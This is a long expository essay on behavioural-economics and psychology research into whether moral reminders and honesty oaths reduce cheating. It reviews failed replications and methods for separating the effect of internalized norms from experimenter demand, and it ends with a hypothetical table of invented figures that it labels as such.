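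Another of these studies, in a library parking lot, used messages closer to a moral reminder. Each handbill carried one of five messages. Of the drivers who read "Please Do Not Litter", 10% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 25% of those who read an invitation to visit an art museum. This comparison has the usual flaw, because the first message is also a plain request. The other three messages concerned recycling, turning off lights and voting, norms that students had rated as progressively less related to littering. Of the drivers who read them, 15%, 18% and 22% littered, respectively. None of these three messages asked anyone not to litter, so the trend suggests that bringing one norm to mind also brings related ones to mind. The trend was significant, but only the request not to litter and the museum invitation differed significantly from each other.

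If a reminder works through salience, it should affect only people who already hold the norm. Two later studies support this. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, ran three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to norms. How strongly they held the norm also mattered only then. In a field study, *Persuasive Trash Cans* found that a verbal prompt, or a trash can designed to bring people's own standards to mind, halved the amount of litter. Neither had an effect in the youngest age group, which a follow-up survey helped to explain by showing that the personal norm against littering varied with age.

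### Five things a reminder could do

A moral reminder could change behaviour through salience or demand, but it could also change a person's beliefs about what others will do, inform her of a rule she did not know, or change her disposition. These possibilities lead to different predictions about behaviour when the choice is private, when time passes between the reminder and the choice, and when regular reminders stop.

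| What the reminder does | The choice is private | Time passes before the choice | The reminders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals what the experimenter wants | Smaller effect on people who want approval, but little change for people who want to help the study | Effect lasts as long as the experimenter still seems to care | Effect ends when the wish seems to have lapsed or someone else takes charge |
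| Makes a held norm salient | Little change | Effect fades as attention moves elsewhere | Behaviour returns to its usual level until something else brings the norm to mind |
| Changes beliefs about what others will do | Little change, except for people who fear others' disapproval | Effect lasts as long as the belief does | Effect lasts until the person sees others behaving differently |
| Informs the person of a rule | Effect disappears for people who only fear a penalty | Effect lasts as long as the person remembers the rule | Little change |
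| Changes the disposition | Little change | Little change | Little change, and the new behaviour extends to situations the reminder never mentioned |

Testing for privacy alone will therefore not identify the mechanism, because an effect that survives in private fits several rows. An effect that fades over time is also ambiguous. If students who list the Ten Commandments are honest immediately afterwards but not the next day, they may have stopped thinking about the norm, or they may have decided that the researcher's interest ended with the session. The researcher could separate these explanations by having something unconnected with the study remind the students of honesty the next day. If the effect returns, salience is the better explanation.

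Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found that drawing people's attention to what others approve of reduced littering even in places other than the one where the reminder occurred. Drawing attention to what others do had a much less general effect. That makes sense if people think that what others do tells them about one place, but that disapproval of littering applies everywhere.

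Effects that outlast the reminder are no easier to interpret. A taxpayer who starts declaring some small income after a letter, and keeps doing so for years, may have become more honest, but she may also have learned that the income was taxable or come to believe that other people declare theirs. Information affects only people who did not know the rule, so it is an unlikely explanation for the grid task, where every student knows that inflating a score is cheating. If the taxpayer declares the income because she thinks others do, she should stop when she learns that her neighbours declare nothing, whereas if she follows a standard for its own sake, she should keep declaring it.

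### The identification problem

In statistics, an identification problem arises when the data could not decide between two explanations however much of it there was. Moral reminders create one, and it helps to set it out step by step:

1. A participant who acts on experimenter demand reports her true score if she believes the experimenter wants true scores.
2. A participant who acts on an internalized norm of honesty reports her true score if the norm is on her mind and nothing masks it.
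3. A reminder to be honest suggests that the experimenter wants true scores, and it also brings the norm to mind.
4. So after the reminder, both participants report their true scores.
5. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second.
6. So a true score after the reminder favours neither explanation.

Step 5 follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If $T$ stands for a true score after the reminder, then

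$$\frac{P(\text{norm}\mid T)}{P(\text{demand}\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid \text{norm})}{P(T\mid \text{demand})}\times\frac{P(\text{norm})}{P(\text{demand})}.$$

The last fraction is the odds on the norm explanation before the experiment. The fraction before it equals one if a true score has a 70% probability under both explanations. The odds then stay the same, however many such participants are added.

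The two explanations probably predict different amounts of honesty, but nobody knows in advance how strong either influence is, so a large effect does not favor either explanation. Both can also be true at once. If $N$ is again the norm's contribution and $D$ is the net contribution of demand, the measured effect is $N + D$, and infinitely many pairs of values give the same sum.

Researchers can separate the norm's effect from demand by changing step 3 so that the experimenter's apparent wishes no longer match the norm. Imagine that a reminder lowers the average claim by 1.45 grids when participants think the researcher hopes for honesty, and by 0.85 when they think the researcher hopes to see cheating. If demand is equally strong in both directions, then $N + D = 1.45$ and $N - D = 0.85$, so the norm ($N$) accounts for 1.15 grids and demand ($D$) for 0.30. The assumption of equal strength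 may be wrong, because participants may not believe that a researcher wants them to cheat, and the suggestion itself could make honesty more salient.

A researcher can also separate the two by asking for something morally neutral, or by bringing the norm to mind in a setting where the person in charge has no apparent preference. Kelman's experiment on segregation did something similar for persuasion. He varied the circumstances so that students' different reasons for agreeing with the speaker led to different answers.

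### Hard cases

Some people don't fit the contrast between compliance and internalized norms. A person may have internalized the norm that one ought to do what a legitimate authority wants. When she reports her true score because the researcher wants her to, she is both complying and following a norm for its own sake.

Such people are not rare. Kelman and Lee Hamilton studied American reactions to the conviction of William Calley, an army lieutenant, for his part in the My Lai massacre during the Vietnam War. In a 1976 survey of Boston residents, they found two groups that tended to obey orders and deny personal responsibility for what they did under them. One group saw obedience as a practical necessity, and the other saw it as a good citizen's moral duty. People who judged policies by their own values were more willing to disobey illegitimate orders.

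Someone from the dutiful group would pass most tests of internalization in an honesty experiment. She would be honest in private and after a delay, and would need no reward. But the norm she has internalized is deference, not honesty. A researcher could discover this only by letting her think that the authority wants false scores. Moral language would not help to separate the two norms and might make them harder to tell apart. Kelman argues that when an authority justifies a demand by appealing to values, the appeal serves mainly as a cue that the demand is binding. A deferential participant may therefore treat a moral reminder as an especially clear order.

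Other people comply at first and adopt the norm later. A child may share her toys to please her parents and, years afterwards, share because she thinks it is right. She should be classified by what sustains the behaviour now, not by how it began. Kelman thought that compliance, identification and internalization all play a part in group therapy. A patient may try out new actions with the therapist or the group in mind as an audience, adopt their view of her, and apply what she has learned to her own life. He also warned that the conditions that best produce new behaviour during a session can make it harder to carry that behaviour into everyday life. His comic book experiment is consistent with this, since the pressure that produced the most agreement in the essays changed people's minds less. A strong reminder could therefore look very effective in the laboratory and still be a poor way of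 getting people to adopt a norm.

Delayed tests are also harder to interpret because participants may adopt a norm after the reminder. If they are still honest a month later, they may have been acting on a norm from the start, or they may have complied at first to please the researcher and since come to value honesty. The delayed test is therefore good evidence of their dispositions at that point, but weak evidence of why the reminder worked initially.

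Some people hold a norm but act on it only when something reminds them, as most participants in Kallgren and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. Bicchieri gives the example of a person who condemns corruption in a country where bribery is widespread. Her convictions alone do not predict whether she will bribe an official, because that also depends on the cues around her. She has a disposition that appears only under certain conditions, much as some materials break only under a hard blow, so it would be wrong to call her behaviour compliance. A stranger's chance remark could trigger it as well as an official notice. The distinction may matter little to someone who has to rely on her, though, since in both cases the good behaviour stops when the reminders do.

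### Matters of degree

Kelman's three processes differ in kind, but he expected people to show a mixture of them, depending on the situation and the relationship. A student may report her true score partly because she values honesty and partly because she would like the study to succeed. Either reason alone might be enough, or she might need both. How much each reason contributed is a meaningful question about the average effect in a group, but it may have no answer for a single act.

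Conditional norms also vary in strength. Bicchieri requires a person to believe that "sufficiently" many others follow the rule, and she allows this threshold to differ between people. One taxpayer may stop declaring her cash income when she thinks a tenth of her neighbours have stopped, and another only when she thinks nearly all of them have. A taxpayer who would keep declaring hers whatever her neighbours did is at the far end of this scale, and only she has internalized the norm in the strict sense.

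Dispositions also come in degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that one thing is more disposed than another to respond to a trigger if it would respond in a larger proportion of the possible situations in which the trigger occurs. On this view, one person is more honest than another if she would tell the truth in a larger share of the situations that offer a chance to lie. This fits how researchers would like to measure honesty, by sampling situations and counting truthful responses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a serious difficulty, which is that there are infinitely many possible situations and no obvious way to weight them. Someone who tells the truth in every laboratory game but lies whenever her manager asks her to could count as very honest or not honest at all, depending on how many of the situations include the manager.

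## Whether reminders reduce cheating at all

Norms and experimenter demand are rival explanations of why moral reminders reduce cheating, so the first question is whether reminders reduce it at all. The best-known evidence is still the experiment with the ten books and the Ten Commandments, which has not held up well. Later studies of signatures, norm messages and oaths have had more mixed results.

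### The theory behind the grid task

Mazar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their theory of self-concept maintenance. In the standard economic account, a person decides whether to cheat by weighing the gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. A student whose worksheet no one checks runs no risk, so on this account she should claim to have solved all 20 grids, but the students who listed books claimed far fewer. Mazar and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

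People can cheat and still think of themselves as honest if they classify the act as something other than dishonesty. Taking a ten-cent pencil from a friend is easier than taking ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, because taking a pencil is the sort of thing friends do. People can also cheat without thinking about their standards at the time. Mazar and colleagues chose the Ten Commandments to counter this inattention. They expected the list to work on students of any religion, even those who couldn't remember a single commandment, because the students would know that the Commandments are moral rules.

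Mazar and colleagues also argue that if a mere reminder has an effect, people must not naturally attend to their standards. That follows only if the reminder works by directing attention. A student who took the list as a hint about what the researcher wanted could have had the standard in mind all along. Their reply to another possible objection, that students saw nothing wrong with claiming a few extra grids, has the same gap. They argue that a moral reminder would then have made no difference, but a student who sees nothing wrong with it might still hold back if she thinks the researcher minds.

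### The replication

The original experiment estimated a reduction of 1.45 grids, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 2.61, so the true effect could have been much smaller. Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original authors' materials and a procedure they had approved. Their main analysis covers 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Among students with unchecked worksheets, those who listed Commandments reported 0.11 *more* grids than those who listed books, with an interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The largest reduction within that interval is about 6% of the original estimate.

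The result hardly depends on which laboratories are included. The Commandments group reported solving 0.17 more grids across all 25 laboratories, and 0.07 more across the ten that met every entry criterion without an exception. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. The reminder also did not work significantly better where students were more religious, a pattern that might have explained a failure outside the United States.

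Verschuere and colleagues also corrected two flaws in the design. In the original, students who had the chance to cheat tore the page of grids out of the booklet and kept it, while the others tore out nothing. Students who looked around could therefore tell that booklets came in different versions, and the experimenters could tell who was able to cheat. Tearing out the page may also have been a demand characteristic, since students told to take away the only evidence of their scores might well have guessed that the researcher was interested in whether they lied. In the replication, students with checked worksheets tore out a blank page.

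The other flaw is that Mazar and colleagues used students' own reports to score unchecked worksheets, but the experimenters' count of correct answers to score checked ones. The two measures can differ even if everyone is honest, because a student may solve a grid and forget to circle the numbers. At the University of Innsbruck, where students were not told to circle them, those who listed books and handed in their worksheets reported an average of 5.59 grids, but the experimenters could confirm only 4.33. Verschuere and colleagues therefore used students' own reports throughout.

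This flaw affects estimates of how much students cheated. When Verschuere and colleagues scored the replication in the original way, students who listed books appeared to inflate their scores by 0.56 grids, compared with 0.15 when the team used the same measure for everyone. Some of the apparent cheating in the original experiment may therefore have been an artefact too. But inconsistent scoring can't explain the reminder's original effect, because both groups in that comparison reported their own scores. The reminder also didn't reduce apparent cheating in the replication under the original scoring, which gave a higher figure after the Commandments (0.83 grids) than after listing books.

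### What the null result rules out

The replication is less informative about cheating than its size suggests, because there was little cheating for the reminders to reduce. The table gives differences in the average number of grids, with 95% confidence intervals for the replication.

| Comparison | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked worksheets: Commandments minus books | −1.45 | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
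| After listing books: unchecked minus checked | 1.16 | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.34) |
| After listing Commandments: unchecked minus checked | −0.35 | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.44) |
| Reduction in cheating after the Commandments | 1.51 | −0.11 (−0.39 to 0.17) |

Students who listed books and kept their worksheets reported only 0.15 grids more than students whose worksheets were checked, and the interval includes zero. The bottom row compares the amount of cheating after the two lists. Its interval extends to a reduction of 0.17 grids, which is more than the 0.15 grids of apparent cheating after the book list. Listing the Commandments did not eliminate cheating, since students who listed them still reported significantly more grids when nobody could check, but it could have reduced cheating by an amount too small to detect.

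The replication therefore provides evidence against a strong effect of the norm or of demand only in this setting. That evidence is much weaker for people who are inclined to cheat by one grid or more.

The failed replication also cannot show that demand produced the original result. Verschuere and colleagues kept the list, its place just before the task and the money, so students had much the same clues to what the researcher wanted. If those clues had lowered claims by 1.45 grids in the original study, they should have lowered them again, provided there was cheating to reduce. The torn page may have been the crucial clue, and the effect may have disappeared because Verschuere and colleagues gave everyone a page to tear out. But they also used different filler tasks, at different universities, about ten years later, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the page. To test this explanation,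 a researcher would have to randomly assign sessions to the original or the revised procedure.

In a commentary described by Medical Xpress (2018), the original authors suggest that the smaller testing groups may have mattered, or that participants now know more about research on dishonesty. Better-informed participants should find it easier to guess the study's purpose, which could strengthen a demand effect. It could also explain why there was so little cheating in either group, since students who recognize a cheating experiment may behave well whichever list they write. The replication team also suggests that the original result may have been due to chance. This seems the simplest explanation, as it requires no difference between the students in the two studies. In 2024 the *Journal of Marketing Research* published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about the replicability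 of the original results, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

### Reminders where people did cheat

Experiments with more cheating are a fairer test of reminders. One group of these experiments varied where people signed a form. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. They argued that signing first makes ethics salient before the temptation arises, when it can still affect what people write. Governments around the world spent time and money applying the idea.

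Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested whether signing first reduces cheating. They ran six experiments with 5,794 people, using dice, word puzzles and grids, and none showed a benefit. In the first of the 2012 experiments, with 101 students, signing first had lowered claimed performance by about one standard deviation. When Kristal and colleagues repeated that experiment with 1,235 people, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. In the repeat, 56% of the comparison group cheated, so a lack of cheating cannot explain the failure to reproduce the effect.

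The 2012 paper also included a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, a gap that random assignment should almost never produce. Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect data, reported in *Clusterfake* that the field experiment contained fabricated data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021 (Mazar, 2023).

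These failures count against both explanations, but only with respect to timing. Signing first gives people an earlier reminder of the norm and an earlier indication of what the researcher wants, and neither made a difference. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about oaths or honor codes in general. Most of their experiments compared signing earlier with signing later, so they can't show what would happen without a signature.

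*Requiem for a Nudge* (Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi, 2020) compared norm messages with a neutral message. In each of 20 rounds, its 1,200 online participants thought of a number from one to six, watched a digital die roll, and then said whether the numbers matched. They earned ten cents for each match they claimed. Because only the participant knew the number, nobody could detect a lie. Before playing, most participants read a true statement about earlier participants. Some read that most had been honest or had disapproved of lying, and others read that a minority had lied or had approved of it. All of them then had to write the message out.

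Honest participants would report a match about 17% of the time, but the control group, which saw no norm message, reported one 45% of the time. With the four messages, the rates were between 41% and 47%, and none differed significantly from the control. In a follow-up, Dimant and colleagues had 217 other people read one of the messages and rate how acceptable lying in the game would be. The messages did not change these ratings, which were already unfavourable to lying.

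Dimant and colleagues think this is why the messages failed. It explains why they failed as information, but not why they failed as reminders. If a reminder works through salience, it should affect the people who already think lying is wrong, and these participants had just typed out a sentence about honesty. Some may not have taken it in. Those who didn't recall their message correctly had about a third higher odds of reporting a match, and many of them had changed its meaning in a convenient direction, for example by remembering a dishonest minority as a majority.

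The result is also some evidence against experimenter demand, since participants could have guessed from the message that the researchers were interested in honesty. The same result would be stronger evidence if the message had asked them to be honest, because a statement about what other people did may not express any wish.

A reminder can increase cheating by suggesting that cheating is possible or common. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which students who signed a declaration before an exam appeared to cheat more than students who did not. The experimenters suspected that the declaration had led students to think cheating was more widespread. If a reminder has this effect on some people but makes others more honest, the two effects could cancel out in the group average.

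### Which oaths work

The strongest evidence that some reminders reduce cheating comes from the tax game in which Zickfeld and colleagues found that ten of 21 oaths raised compliance. Young (2025) reports in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that a quarter of all participants declared less than they had earned, and almost a third of these declared nothing. The most successful oath nearly halved tax evasion.

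The other eleven oaths had no significant effect, even though everyone who read them knew that the researchers wanted honest answers. Young explains that 20 of the 21 oaths added a longer statement to a plain declaration that the person would provide honest information. Knowing what the researchers want therefore does not seem to be enough to make people honest when lying pays. The eleven oaths may still have had small effects. The smallest effect among the successful oaths was 4.5 points, so an oath that raised compliance by two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

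The less successful oaths tended to refer to moral character or to society in general (e.g. "I am an honest person" or "Honesty fosters trust in society"). Oaths that mentioned guilt or a threat to one's self-image did no better. This is a problem for the theory of self-concept maintenance, because these oaths draw attention to what, according to the theory, people want to protect.

The oaths that worked were more specific. In the most effective one, participants declared that they would be honest when reporting their final income from the task. Another included the statement that reporting is either honest or dishonest. Others mentioned a specific consequence of lying, such as less money for the Red Cross, which received the tax. These results fit the other half of Mazar and colleagues' theory, that people cheat by finding a more flattering description of what they are doing. People who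 have just declared that reporting is either honest or dishonest would find it hard to dismiss an understated income as a rounding error.

Judging by wording alone, the most effective oath looks more like a clear request than a strong moral commitment, because it names the exact act the researcher cares about and gives no reason to be honest. The oaths about character and trust have more moral content and did worse. But according to Young, the researchers think specific wording works by making a lie harder to justify to oneself. Only someone who already holds a standard of honesty needs to justify a lie, so if the researchers are right, a clearer request works because of an internalized norm. The oaths about the Red Cross are also evidence against a pure request effect, since they give a moral reason.

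Zickfeld and colleagues also varied how people took the oath and when, either before they started earning or just before they declared their income. The difference in timing could have helped separate the explanations, since a delay should weaken salience more than demand. According to Young, timing made little difference, though oaths were slightly more effective just before the declaration. But the game was short, so the norm may have stayed in mind despite the delay.

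The most successful oath worked better when people typed it out than when they ticked a box, and so did one in which people acknowledged that honest reporting was their responsibility. Typing a sentence may strengthen the sense of having promised something, but it also makes people read the request. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, an earlier version of the paper by Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, found only limited evidence that any such factor changed the effect of the oaths. These comparisons therefore do not show whether the oaths work as requests or as commitments.

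Peer and colleagues studied involvement more closely in four experiments with more than 5,000 people, using an online version of the grid task. Participants pledged to report a grid as solved only after checking that they had found two numbers that added up to 10, which is practically an instruction. Reading and agreeing to the pledge mostly did not reduce cheating, but copying it out did, and the effect lasted through a short delay and into a second task.

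If people only needed to know what the researcher wanted, reading the pledge should have been enough. But copying it also made people pay more attention to the text, so some who only read it may have missed the request. Signing with a first name or initials avoids part of this problem because it adds nothing to the pledge's content. In one of the experiments, adding such a signature made the pledge about as effective as copying it. This supports commitment as the explanation more than a clearer request, though people who have just given their names may also feel more exposed to the researcher's judgment.

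The content of the promise also matters. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that an honesty oath reduced dishonesty but commitment to another person did not, so feeling committed in general is not enough. But the honesty oath also made it clearer what the researchers wanted, so we can't tell from this result whether participants were following a norm of honesty or trying to please the researchers.

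*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* offers a better clue. Participants could send another person a false message for money. Without an oath, 56% of messages were dishonest, and with one, 41% were, a difference that was not quite significant even on a lenient one-sided test. But the oath cut selfish lies, which hurt the other person, by more than half, and had much less effect on lies that benefited both people. A request to tell the truth applies equally to both kinds of lie. If participants were only doing as the researcher asked, both kinds should have fallen by similar proportions, unless participants assumed the researcher objected more to selfish lies.

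The tax game cannot directly test the effect of moral content, because Zickfeld and colleagues compared the oaths only with one another and with no oath. A direct test would need a comparison group that is simply asked to report accurately, much as Dal Bó and Dal Bó compared the golden rule with a plain request to contribute.

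## Laboratory tests that separate demand from moral content

To separate the effect of a reminder's moral content from that of demand, researchers can give some participants a request with no moral content and see how much of the reminder's effect it reproduces. They can also tell participants what result they hope to find and measure how much behavior shifts toward it, or look for two tasks where the same reminder makes people more honest in one and less honest in the other.

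### A bare request as the control

Dal Bó and Dal Bó recruited 320 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to play 20 rounds of the two-person public goods game. Before each round, a computer paired the students at random within groups of eight. After round 10, each group saw one of five messages, with 64 students per message. One message was blank. Another was a bare request that began, "You could consider allocating all your endowment to the joint account." Two moral messages gave the golden rule and the utilitarian standard, and the last message said that game theory assumes rational, self-regarding people maximize their own payoffs. Every message except the blank one ended by stating the contribution it implied, which was 10 points for the request and 0 for the game theory message.

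Contributions had fallen over the first ten rounds, as they normally do in this game. The table gives average contributions in points.

| Message | Round 10 | Round 11 | Change | Average of last ten rounds minus average of first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.64 | 2.18 | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Bare request | 1.77 | 3.70 | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Golden rule | 1.11 | 4.38 | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | 2.47 | 4.97 | +2.50 | +0.37 |

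A pause in the game tends to raise contributions by itself, which is why they rose even after the blank message. If the different influences simply add up, the rise after the golden rule message splits into three parts:

$$3.27 = \underbrace{0.54}_{\text{restarting}} + \underbrace{1.39}_{\text{request}} + \underbrace{1.34}_{\text{moral content}}$$

On this reading, the request had about as much effect as the moral content. The rise after the golden rule message was significantly larger than the rise after the request, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

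The figure of 1.34 depends heavily on comparing changes from round 10, though. The groups that saw the golden rule happened to contribute the least in that round, so they had the most room to rise, while the groups that saw the utilitarian message contributed the most. If we compare levels in round 11 instead, contributions were only 0.68 points higher after the golden rule than after the request, and 1.27 points higher after the utilitarian message. Averaged over the two moral messages, the advantage over the request is about one point either way, which is probably a better estimate of what moral content added in the next round.

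The utilitarian message did not raise contributions significantly more than the request did from round 10 to round 11. Its advantage over the request was clear only across the whole second half of the game, when it averaged 1.21 points. The golden rule also had a significant advantage in those rounds, of 0.85 points. The request had no lasting effect, since contributions fell as much in those groups as in the groups that saw a blank message. The effects of the moral messages faded more slowly, but by the last rounds contributions were no longer significantly higher after them.

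### Whether the two messages carry equal demand

We can read the 1.34 points as the effect of moral content only if we assume that the golden rule message and the request put students under equal pressure to please the researcher. Dal Bó and Dal Bó state the same condition, concluding that demand can't be the whole explanation to the extent that the request triggers similar demand effects.

The golden rule message may carry more demand than the request. "You could consider" is a tentative way to ask for something. A researcher who calls an action moral seems to care more about it, and a student who then keeps her points risks looking immoral as well as uncooperative. Kelman's view that moral language signals that a demand is binding also supports this doubt. If the golden rule message carried twice as much demand as the request, demand would account for 2.78 points. Adding the 0.54 for restarting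 slightly exceeds the full rise of 3.27, which leaves nothing for moral content to explain. The conclusion therefore depends on the moral message carrying less than about twice the demand of the request.

The request's 1.39 points could also overstate demand. A student may have followed the request because she expected her partner to follow it, or because it made her think about cooperating, rather than to please anyone.

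The game theory message was just as explicit about what to do, so students who simply followed on-screen suggestions should have stopped contributing. Contributions fell by 0.09 points after it, compared with a rise of 0.54 after the blank message, and the difference was not quite significant. This is only weak evidence against simple compliance, because contributions were already low and had little room to fall. Dal Bó and Dal Bó also cite an experiment by Donald Dale and John Morgan in which recommending the largest possible contribution worked less well than recommending a moderate one and, if anything, reduced contributions. That result makes it less likely that the moral messages worked merely because they were more forceful requests.

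Dal Bó and Dal Bó made sure students knew that the computer had picked their message at random, so that nobody would take it as a comment on how the group had been playing. This probably also weakened demand, because a randomly drawn message is a poor guide to what the researcher hopes to see. Some demand may have remained, since the researchers had written all the messages and each student saw only one.

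A researcher could check the assumption by showing each message to other students and asking how much they think the researcher wants them to contribute. The researcher could also test a forceful request that gives no moral reason. If contributions rose no more than after the mild request, stronger demand could not explain the advantage of the moral messages. Dal Bó and Dal Bó would still leave open whether students responded to the principle or only to the word "moral".

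### Students' own standards and their expectations of others

Moral content could have raised contributions by changing what students wanted to do or what they expected their partners to do. Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran two more experiments to distinguish between these explanations, using only the blank message and the golden rule.

In one follow-up experiment, 136 students knew there was at most a 50% chance that any other member of their group had seen the same message. Contributions rose by 1.52 points after the golden rule and 0.35 after the blank message, so the golden rule added 1.17 points. It had added 2.73 in the original experiment, where everyone in the group saw the same message. The rise after the golden rule was significantly smaller than in the original, so expectations about other members matter. Demand does not easily explain the drop, because a student who wants to please the researcher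 has the same reason to contribute whatever the others have read. The drop is what we would expect if people follow a norm of cooperation on condition that others do.

In the other experiment, 132 students learned that their partner had seen a blank message. Half of them saw the golden rule and half a blank message. They then played a single round, so nobody had a reason to contribute more in the hope of making her partner more generous later. Contributions rose by 2.10 points after the golden rule and by 0.26 after the blank message. Since both groups knew the same thing about their partners, Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that the message also changed students' preferences.

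But a wish to please the researcher is also a preference, and this experiment had no condition with the request alone. The golden rule added 1.84 points here, and the request alone had added 1.39 in the original experiment, so an unknown part of the change in preferences may be demand. The golden rule also had a larger effect when the partner had certainly not seen it than when the partner might have, although weaker expectations should have made the effect smaller. Each point was worth more money in the single-round experiment, and the estimates come from small samples, so the comparison can't show how much of the original effect came from expectations.

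A further experiment found a change in behaviour that the message did not call for. After each round, students could pay a quarter of a point to take one point away from their partner. The golden rule raised contributions by 3.11 points, and ten rounds later they were still 1.93 points above their earlier level. Over the second half of the game, students who had seen the golden rule also increased their spending on punishment, while those who had seen the blank message did not. A student who has come to think that people ought to contribute has a reason to pay to punish others, whereas one who contributes only because a message suggests it has no obvious reason to do so. However, students might also think that punishing people helps the researcher.

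### Inducing demand on purpose

A bare request measures the response to one wording. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a more general method. It uses demand treatments, which deliberately tell participants what the experimenter hopes or expects. By pushing participants' beliefs about the experiment in both directions, researchers can see how much difference those beliefs could make.

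The method rests on a simple model of a participant who chooses an action $a$, such as the number of heads to report after a series of coin flips:

$$U(a) = v(a) + \phi \, a \, E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is the action's value to the participant for reasons unrelated to the researcher. It includes the money and any discomfort about lying, so an internalized norm belongs in this term. $E[h]$ is the participant's belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (certain that the researcher wants a lower number) to 1 (certain that the researcher wants a higher one), and $\phi$ is how much the participant cares about pleasing the researcher. The participant picks the action that maximizes $U(a)$.

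If either $\phi$ or $E[h]$ is zero, the participant takes what de Quidt and colleagues call the natural action, the one that maximizes $v(a)$ alone. Otherwise she moves further from it the more she cares about what the researcher wants, the surer she is of what that is, and the less she loses by deviating. In one task, participants earned points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that being sure the researcher wanted hard work was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points to participants, a fifth of what some of them were paid for the same points.

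Researchers cannot observe the natural action, but they can bound it under two assumptions. The first is that asking for more never lowers the average response and asking for less never raises it. In the model, this holds if participants do not want to defy the researcher. The second is that the natural action lies between the responses to the two demand treatments. This holds if the treatments are more informative than the cues already in the experiment, so that a treatment can reverse participants' earlier guess about what the researcher wants.

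De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. For the weak hint, they told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. For the strong hint, they told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less. The table shows the difference between the average responses to the "more" and "less" versions of each hint, in standard deviations.

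| Task | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between money now and in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Investing in a project with known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Investing in a project with unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Pressing keys without pay for performance | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for 1 cent per 100 points | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reporting the number of heads in ten coin flips | 0.04 | 0.60 |
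| Sharing a dollar with a stranger (dictator game) | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Offering a split that the other player can refuse | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Setting the smallest acceptable offer | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Sending money that grows and that the other player may return | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Returning some of that money | 0.29 | 1.06 |

The strong hints made a significant difference in every task, but the weak hints usually did not. Both shifted participants' guesses about the hypothesis by similar amounts, so the strong hints did not work just by helping people figure out what the researchers wanted. People who received them may have been more certain of their guesses, which a yes-or-no question would not show, or more willing to act on a request than on an expectation.

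The coin-flip task is the closest to the experiments on cheating. Participants received 10 cents for each head they reported. With the weak hint, they reported an average of 5.37 heads when told that the researchers expected more and 5.30 when told that the researchers expected fewer. With the strong hint, which presented reporting more or fewer heads as a favour, the averages were 6.06 and 5.10. The average was therefore close to the five expected from honest reporting when fewer heads would be a favour, although the hint did not mention honesty. Some participants may have under-reported while others still cheated.

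Jacquemet and colleagues tested an honesty oath in a very similar task, and it lowered the average report by 0.27 heads. That is about four times the difference between the two weak hints, but less than a third of the difference between the two strong ones. Merely knowing what the researcher expected would probably not have produced the oath's effect, but an explicit request, which an oath more closely resembles, could have.

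De Quidt and colleagues also had about 1,000 people play the dictator game or the investment game twice, first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their behaviour, and 5% moved the opposite way. Participants who do the opposite of what is requested therefore seem to be rare, at least in tasks without a moral lecture.

### Calculating bounds on a reminder's effect

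To bound the effect of a treatment, researchers give each hint to a separate group with the treatment and a separate group without it. Suppose a moral reminder is meant to lower the number of grids that people claim. Let $a^-$ and $a^+$ stand for average claims after hints for lower and higher scores, $C$ for the control condition and $R$ for the reminder. The reduction that the reminder would cause if nobody cared about the researcher's wishes then lies between

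$$a^-_C - a^+_R \quad \text{and} \quad a^+_C - a^-_R.$$

The lower limit on the reminder's effect comes from comparing people who got a hint to claim less and no reminder with people who got the reminder and a hint to claim more. If the reminder group still claims less, beliefs about what the researcher wants can't explain the whole effect.

In a hypothetical example, when neither group gets a hint, the control group claims 6.2 grids and the reminder group claims 4.7, so the measured reduction is 1.5 grids.

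| Invented average claims | Hint for lower scores | Hint for higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hint, no reminder | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Weak hint, reminder | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Strong hint, no reminder | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Strong hint, reminder | 3.8 | 6.1 |

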